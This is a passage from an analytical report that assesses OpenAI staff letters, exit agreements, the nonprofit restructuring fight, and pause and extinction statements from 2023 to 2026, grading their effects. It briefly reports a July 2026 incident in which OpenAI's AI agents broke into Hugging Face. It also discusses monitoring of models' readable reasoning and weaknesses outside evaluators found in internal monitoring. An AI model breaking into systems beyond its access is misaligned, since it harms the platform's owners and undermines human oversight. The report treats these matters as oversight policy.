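| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Stop threatening the equity of people who leave | 3 | Strong |
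| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Protect staff who raise concerns about risk | 2 | Weak |
| Restructuring, 2025 | Halt the plan and keep the nonprofit in control | 2 | Strong for the attorneys general, moderate for the letters |
| Greg Brockman's donations, June 2026 | Stop funding a political group that opposes AI regulation | 2 | Strong |
| Dismissed researchers' letter, October 2026 | Keep outside auditors, readable models and open debate | 0 so far | None needed |

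Studying a single company removes only some of the differences between cases. OpenAI had about 770 employees in 2023 and has since become a far larger business, so a letter signed by 700 people would put less pressure on it today.

### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. According to Fortune (2024), the board complained that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The directors said little more in public. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that they had found that Altman misrepresented the safety approvals for some additions to GPT-4 and failed to tell them about a test Microsoft ran in India. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had sent fellow director Helen Toner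 files about what he considered Altman's lies.

Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed that night. Over the weekend, investors led by Microsoft and Thrive Capital pressed the board to reverse its decision, according to a timeline by Neuron Makers. The talks stalled on Sunday over who would control the board, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.

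Early on Monday Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft. Six and a half hours after reporting the announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI staff were threatening to quit, according to its article *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. They wrote that they might move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Over 700 people signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Brockman later said that about 95% of employees had signed and that the rush briefly crashed Google Docs, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

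OpenAI's staff took little of the usual risk in threatening to leave. Microsoft had promised them all jobs under Sam Altman, the boss they wanted, and hardly anyone would have stayed to keep OpenAI running.

Staff also had less to lose by leaving than it might seem. A planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to TBPN Digest, but buyers had agreed to that price when Altman was in charge. If he stayed away and the researchers left, the shares might be worth little even to those who remained.

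A less flattering explanation for the letter is that employees wanted to protect the same money. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) argued that most employees preferred to work at something like a conventional start-up, where their equity would be worth millions. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself probably mattered too.

The directors could in principle have let the company collapse, since their duty was to its mission and not to its investors. But the same researchers would then have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could restrain them, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give way.

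Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Microsoft would have had to hire hundreds of people at once and compensate them for the shares they gave up. But if they had left, the damage (D in the inequality p × D > C) would have been close to the value of the whole company, so the threat could work even if many of the signatories were bluffing.

The board gave way late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In return, the departing directors kept Altman and Brockman off the new board and got Altman to accept an outside investigation. The investigators concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined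 the board that month.

D'Angelo stayed on the board, so staff did not get everything they asked for, but they got what they cared about, and a score of 3 is fair. The board had resisted investors on Sunday but gave in within two days of the letter, which suggests that the letter was decisive. The evidence is moderate because the letter and Microsoft's offer arrived almost together, and each made the other more powerful.

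The 2023 employee petition at OpenAI was probably the most effective in the history of AI, and it weakened the board, whose job was to restrain the company. Threats to quit help staff get what most of them want, which in 2023 was not more oversight.

### The exit agreements

Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, reported that experts still expected people to leave after the settlement. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team together on controlling future AI systems, both resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

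On 17 May Vox reported that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI because the company asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many people were worth much more than their salary.

Altman replied on X the next day. TechRepublic reports that he was "embarrassed" by the provision and said OpenAI would change it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

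This was the quickest full concession in the series, and it came without a petition or a mass threat to resign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, had refused to sign and was ready to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His refusal made it hard for OpenAI to present the clause as a formality.

OpenAI gave up little by conceding. If Altman was right that the company had never used the clause, it was useful only as a threat, and once it became public it mostly served as a warning to job candidates. The evidence that public pressure caused the change is strong, because Altman responded within a day and admitted fault in a way that made him look bad. The concession also had a later effect, since former employees could now join public campaigns against OpenAI without risking their savings.

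### "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that confidentiality agreements often prevent the people who know most about AI risks from speaking about them. Laws protecting whistleblowers were little help, they argued, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal. The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

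They made four demands of every frontier company:

| Demand | What OpenAI did | What other companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Do not stop people criticising the company over risks | Dropped its exit terms in May 2024, before the letter | Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns |
| Let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts | Announced an internal hotline in March 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October | Anthropic set up an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy |
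| Support a culture of open criticism | Agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" | No clear change |
| Do not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail | No matching promise | No matching promise |

The dates suggest that the letter had little effect. OpenAI had already conceded the first demand because of Vox's reporting, and it announced its hotline after the investigation into Altman's dismissal. The company runs that hotline itself, whereas the signatories had asked for a route to people outside the company. Anthropic made its promise a month after the letter, but in reply to a separate discussion about its own agreements. The outcome scores a 2, based on weak evidence.

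A California law in force since January 2026 goes further than the companies did. It requires large frontier companies to give staff an anonymous way to report serious risks, and bars them from punishing certain safety employees for telling the authorities about those risks.

Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University, told TechRepublic that employees' letters "don't amount to much without the support of the public". She recommended op-eds, pressure on boards and withholding investment. Her scepticism about this letter was reasonable, but OpenAI's staff had shown seven months earlier that a letter could succeed when nearly everyone signed it and had other jobs to go to.

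Platformer complained that the signatories were vague. The only specific allegation Kokotajlo made to the New York Times was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. His allegation seems to have had some basis, since the incident closely resembles the test in India that, according to TBPN Digest, Altman had not disclosed to the board. But the signatories were complaining partly because they couldn't be more specific, and they were asking for permission to say more.

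### The fight over the nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would receive shares but lose control. The staff letter of 2023 had begun to weaken the board's power to overrule the business, and the plan would, in effect, have removed it.

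In April 2025, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan, mainly because they doubted that OpenAI's nonprofit would get a fair price for what it was giving up. The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees who also opposed the plan asked a judge to let them submit arguments in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company.

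On 23 April more than 30 people published a letter on a website called Not For Private Gain. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that they included nine former OpenAI employees, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021. The signatories asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to halt the restructuring, make OpenAI disclose more about it and ensure that the nonprofit stayed in control.

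Their argument was partly legal. OpenAI's founding documents committed it to a charitable purpose, and the signatories said that giving up control of AGI would betray the public, whom the charity existed to serve. They also warned the two attorneys general that the officials would lose their own power to protect the public, because that power depended on the nonprofit's control of the company.

OpenAI replied that the plan would strengthen the nonprofit and give the company a structure similar to those of Anthropic and xAI. It added that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

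On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would get ordinary shares instead of capped returns. Altman and Taylor, by then the board's chair, said the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

The attorneys general could do OpenAI far more harm than the signatories could. Bonta oversees charities' assets in California, and Jennings had authority because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware. The company needed both of them to accept the plan, and Goldman notes that it had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. A delay of a few months could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. Because investors accepted continued nonprofit control, keeping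 it cost the company much less than that.

It is harder to say how much the letters contributed. Both attorneys general had started asking questions in 2024, so they knew there was a problem before the 30 experts wrote to them. OpenAI's statement credited "civic leaders", which describes the coalition of nonprofits better than OpenAI's former staff. But the former employees could explain from experience why the nonprofit's control mattered, and the campaigners gave the attorneys general public support for confronting one of California's most valuable companies. The evidence that the letters made a difference is therefore moderate.

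Campaigners kept up the pressure after May, while the details were still undecided and "control" could mean very little. In June two watchdog groups questioned the company's leadership and its commitment to safety in "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing terms with both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When the directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

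These terms are stronger than a bare promise of nonprofit control, and officials can enforce them. Their main weakness is that the two boards were nearly identical at the start. Everyone on the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. People who run a business may find it hard to overrule it on behalf of a charity. The signatories had wanted to stop the restructuring and got a better version of it, so the outcome is a 2.

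### Brockman and the super PAC

By 2026 OpenAI's leaders faced a dispute over politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025, supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and campaigns against those who want stricter regulation. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

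Brockman said that this was a personal donation. But many OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. OpenAI publicly supports regulation, but money from Brockman, its president, was helping to defeat politicians who also supported it.

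On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a statement that OpenAI published the same day, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). In it, the company said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans were acting for themselves and that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. The statement clarified the company's position for critics but left the Brockmans free to keep donating.

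Ten days later Brockman went further, telling staff on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited the employees with changing Brockman's position.

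Brockman's message is good evidence for that view, because he was writing privately to the people who had complained and said he regretted that they had been distracted. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes several outside pressures, including growing public hostility to AI and a letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject the super PAC's money. Hostility to AI may have influenced Brockman, but the letter came in September, three months after his message. OpenAI employees pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance in July, which was also too late to have influenced the message.

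There are still reasons to doubt that employees forced Brockman's decision. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so he was already holding it back more than two months before he wrote to staff. He had also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He may have already wanted to stop donating, and the complaints gave him a reason. The decision also saves him $25 million unless he donates later, which his wording leaves him free to do.

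The result is a 2 because Brockman stopped giving but did not ask for the first donation back or turn against the group. His decision did not cripple Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But it showed that OpenAI staff could still sway a senior executive without a public letter, three months after criticism had led the company to amend its military contract. In August, Pho and Waldron's *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (2026) found that employees' own political donations were closer to those of Anthropic's side than to Brockman's.

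### Three dismissals and a letter

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

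On 8 October the three published a letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies with a role in overseeing safety, including the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers the attorneys general had secured a year earlier. They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three requests:

- **Outside auditors.** OpenAI should keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to limit it.
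- **Readable reasoning.** OpenAI should not adopt designs that make its models harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and reading it can reveal that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Newer designs may do more of this reasoning in a form that people can't read.
- **Open debate.** OpenAI should publicly confirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

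OpenAI had already accepted much of the second request in principle. The letter quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures". But promising not to build such models could put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage if they turned out to be more capable and a rival built them anyway. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to make the commitment together, which would reduce that disadvantage for each of them.

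OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what the researchers had done, though *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

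The three researchers gave different explanations for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it within minutes. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They denied leaking information to the press about models that are harder to monitor.

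On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

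A company has legitimate reasons to protect details of its models, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check later what a researcher disclosed. Wang's case also had little to do with outside safety groups, so it is less likely that OpenAI dismissed all three for working with such groups. But OpenAI accused the three publicly without describing their conduct, which left their colleagues to guess what might get them dismissed. That could discourage safety staff from speaking to outsiders even if every accusation was true.

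The dismissals are also relevant to the fourth "Right to Warn" demand, which OpenAI never accepted. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI rejects that interpretation, but it made no specific commitment in 2024 that outsiders could now hold it to.

The three had little leverage of their own because they had already lost their jobs and couldn't threaten to resign. They closed their 2026 letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line that hundreds of employees had posted as a threat in November 2023 to get Altman back. The three used it to appeal to their colleagues, but no comparable group of employees has publicly threatened to leave.

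By 23 October OpenAI had not announced a new commitment on readable reasoning or new rules for working with outside groups. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. Signing the contracts would not by itself be a concession to the letter, because Altman had promised the assessors access before the dismissals. The terms will matter more, especially whether the assessors can speak freely to safety staff. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week trial that summer. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting systems in use, but METR had not checked.

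## What did the 2023 to 2025 calls for a pause change?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked every AI company to stop training its most powerful models for six months. None agreed. Two months later, the chief executives of three frontier companies signed a much vaguer statement about the risk of human extinction. Supporters of both texts argue that they influenced governments rather than companies.

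| Campaign | Demand | Outcome | Evidence that pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause, voluntary or imposed | 0 | None needed |
| The same letter | New government oversight of AI | 2, partly reversed | Weak |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | 2 | Moderate for Britain, weak elsewhere |
| PauseAI and Stop AI protests, 2023–2025 | A pause or a permanent ban | 0 | None needed |
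| Gemini 2.5 Pro letter, August 2025 | Explain government testing and set dates for safety reports | 2 | Weak |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Stop the race, or promise to stop if rivals do | 0 | None needed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | 0 | None needed |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies didn't pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

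The letter also asked for lasting changes, including AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. It did not ask anyone to stop using existing models or stop AI research in general.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few researchers at DeepMind. Fortune (2023) noted on 30 March that nobody from OpenAI had signed. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, did sign, but a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have restrained his larger rivals much more than his own company.

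Some of the early signatures were fake. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before the official release, but FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to Pirate Wires that neither had signed (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Asia Business Daily reported that the list had also included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter (*'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*).

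FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the letter before its planned release and that people had maliciously added names. It then tightened its checks on signatures. The mistake gave critics an easy way to attack the letter in its first week, but there is no sign that it affected how the companies responded.

### What the companies did

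Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he couldn't simply tell his engineers to stop if other companies carried on. "There is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved," he said (Fortune, 2023). FLI had anticipated this objection by asking for a pause that covered everyone, but it could not make the companies trust one another.

Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) reviewed the six months after the letter. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, about four months after signing. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Meta was reportedly preparing a model to match OpenAI's best, and OpenAI enabled its chatbot to handle images and speech.

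OpenAI may have done part of what the letter asked. In April Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. In May he told senators that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. But he described this as OpenAI's existing plan, objected to a pause of fixed length, and offered no way for outsiders to check, so it doesn't count as a concession.

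The cost theory predicts this result. A pause would have cost each company a great deal, especially if a rival cheated, and the signatories did not threaten to do anything if the companies refused. The DeepMind researchers who signed had not said they would resign. King found that media attention helps a boycott succeed, but it was not enough here, even though few open letters have had more coverage.

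### Did the signatories expect a pause?

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said six months after the letter that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main aim was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. He had an obvious reason to say this, since the pause he had called for did not happen.

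Earlier evidence suggests that many signatories agreed with him. In the two months after the letter came out, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, most of them early signatories, and received 37 contributions. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported that almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most contributors did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter described. They wanted to warn developers, regulators and the public that AI was moving too fast.

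The sample is small, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. They also answered after companies had begun to reject a pause. Still, the study suggests that many signatories used the call for a pause to get attention. One of them, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and that the companies had probably slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

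This affects the letter's influence as well as its grade, because executives and officials have less reason to negotiate over a demand if they suspect that the signatories don't expect it to be met or don't fully support it.

### Why company heads signed the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

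According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people found it hard to raise AI's most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. Keeping the statement short also left out divisive details such as a deadline, a proposed law or an estimate of how likely extinction was. People who wanted to halt AI could therefore sign it alongside people who wanted to build it first and more carefully.

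Company heads therefore gave up almost nothing by signing. Signing could even help them, because it made them look responsible and presented the problem as a global one. Altman had already asked the Senate for a licensing system two weeks earlier.

*Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the statement, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta, where LeCun had long dismissed fears of extinction from AI. The executives who signed publicly accepted that their own industry might endanger everyone, which was harder for politicians to dismiss than a warning from a campaign group.

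### Did governments listen?

Tegmark credited the pause letter with prompting US Senate hearings. The transcript of the best-known hearing, on 16 May 2023, provides only limited support for his claim.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley opened by saying that the hearing couldn't have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said the public had been fascinated with GPT and other AI tools for several months. Neither mentioned the letter in his opening remarks, though a memorandum from FLI is one of ten outside submissions in the record.

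Hawley raised the letter near the end, wrongly describing it as a call to halt all AI development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter and was testifying, corrected him. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to limit mass deployment until companies could show that their systems were safe. Blumenthal compared a pause to "sticking our head in the sand". Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic. The letter had reached the Senate's agenda, but two of the three senators who discussed it rejected its main demand.

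In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also required reports on very large computing clusters.

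Both measures resemble items on the pause letter's longer list, but neither document mentions the letter or the extinction statement. The ideas were also not FLI's alone, since the letter quoted OpenAI's suggestion that companies might one day need independent review and limits on the growth of computing power. The evidence that the letter caused these measures is weak. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

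European leaders left a clearer record. ANSA (2023) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited the extinction statement in September 2023 when she called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. On 26 October Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted the same statement in a speech on AI's dangers, according to the transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*.

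In the same speech, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for the government. The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising AI's potential to cause catastrophic harm. The institute still exists and is now called the AI Security Institute. But Sunak also said he would not rush to regulate, and no government treated AI as seriously as nuclear war, so the statement scores a 2.

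### ChatGPT as the rival explanation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the rise in interest and investment in AI, and that worries about extinction followed from it. Hawley's opening remarks suggest that ChatGPT also explains the Senate's interest. Governments would probably have held hearings and written rules in 2023 even if nobody had published either text.

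ChatGPT doesn't explain as well why politicians began to talk about extinction. At the May hearing, Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Five months later, the British prime minister was warning that humanity could lose control of AI. His government had also changed its position quickly. On 29 March, when ChatGPT was already famous, it had published a white paper proposing light regulation by existing agencies.

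There were other new influences in between besides the two texts. Hinton left Google in early May to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the press covered his warnings widely. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats six days before the extinction statement came out. Private access to the prime minister may have mattered more than any public text.

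The most likely account is that ChatGPT made governments pay attention to AI, company heads and well-known scientists persuaded some of those governments to take the risk of extinction seriously, and the statement gave leaders a respectable sentence to quote. There is moderate evidence that the statement influenced Britain, because Sunak used it to justify his approach in the speech that announced the institute.

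The effect on public opinion is even harder to isolate. Tegmark pointed to a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and said opinion had changed after the letter. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But GPT-4's release, both texts and most of ChatGPT's early spread came within those eight months, so the polls can't separate their effects. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts and found that the voters wanted slower development than the experts did. A single survey taken after both texts can't show whether they caused this difference.

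### Did the warnings distract from present harms?

Many AI researchers thought the pause letter was making people worry about the wrong things. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it a misleading letter about "sci-fi AI dangers". The first work the letter cites is the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. She and her co-authors objected that the letter focused on imagined future systems while companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased products.

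FLI answered that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported rules to deal with them. But a campaign can crowd out other causes even when its organizers don't intend it to.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract readers from current harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such messages raised concern about catastrophes without reducing concern about current harms. The simplest version of the criticism, that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, is therefore probably wrong.

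The same review points out that the experiment doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An official may care about two problems but have time to work on only one. The Bletchley summit partly supports the critics, because it concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 unions, charities and other signatories complained to Sunak that it had marginalised the people AI was already affecting. But the American executive order covered discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection as well as the largest models. The letters may have narrowed the agenda of one summit, but the record for 2023 doesn't show that they pushed present harms out of policy generally.

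### Protests and hunger strikes

Once it was clear that companies would not pause, some campaigners began protesting outside their offices. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, lobbies politicians and holds lawful protests for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. Stop AI, based in California, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and uses civil disobedience. Police have arrested several of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

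These groups could return week after week, which a letter's signatories can't do, but neither group won a pause or a ban. Their protests were small, usually dozens of people, and their targets didn't depend on them as staff or important customers. Blocking a door for an afternoon disrupts a frontier company far less than halting its research would.

In September 2025 two activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. He continued for about a month. Michaël Trazzi began his strike outside Google DeepMind in London and ended it sooner, for health reasons.

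Trazzi's demand was more carefully designed. He asked Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Pichai had said in 2023 that Google couldn't pause while others carried on, and a conditional promise would have met that objection. DeepMind would also have had to give up little unless every rival made the same promise. It still didn't make the promise during the strike. A hunger strike puts pressure on a company mainly through publicity and the consciences of its staff, and this one seems to have created too little of either kind of pressure.

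### Google's late safety report

PauseAI came closest to winning a concession when it asked for much less than a pause. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which followed the one at Bletchley, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they tested their most advanced models. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent breach of the voluntary commitments Google made to the US government in 2023 and of its promises at international summits.

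Google published a report later that month. According to the background notes to the letter that PauseAI later organised, Google added on 28 April that outside testers had examined the model, but didn't name them. Another complaint in the notes was that Google would not say whether any government had taken part.

PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs to ask for support. Sixty parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The group later grew to 63 and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who warned in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) of "a dangerous race" if companies treated such commitments as optional.

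In a letter to Google, UK lawmakers asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025). The letter did not prompt the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out four months earlier.

Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. It published safety information with the model and said it had given Britain's AI Security Institute early access. This met part of the signatories' demand, but not their request for a timeline covering all future models. The letter may have helped, since the signatories could question ministers and change the law. But journalists' criticism of Google since April could also explain the change, as could the European code of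 practice the company had signed, which required safety documentation for advanced models.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, FLI went beyond its earlier call for a six-month pause and published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such AI would be safe and controllable.

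More than 700 people had signed the open letter at its launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The total soon passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

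Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Both statements addressed much the same risk, but agreeing with the new one would have meant giving up what their companies were trying to build. No frontier company accepted the prohibition, and no major government imposed it. Broad support for it could still matter to politicians, who need votes from both left and right, but it gave the companies little reason to change course. When some of the companies' employees took up the subject in 2026, they asked for AI development to be paced rather than banned.

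## What followed the 2026 staff letter on pacing AI development?

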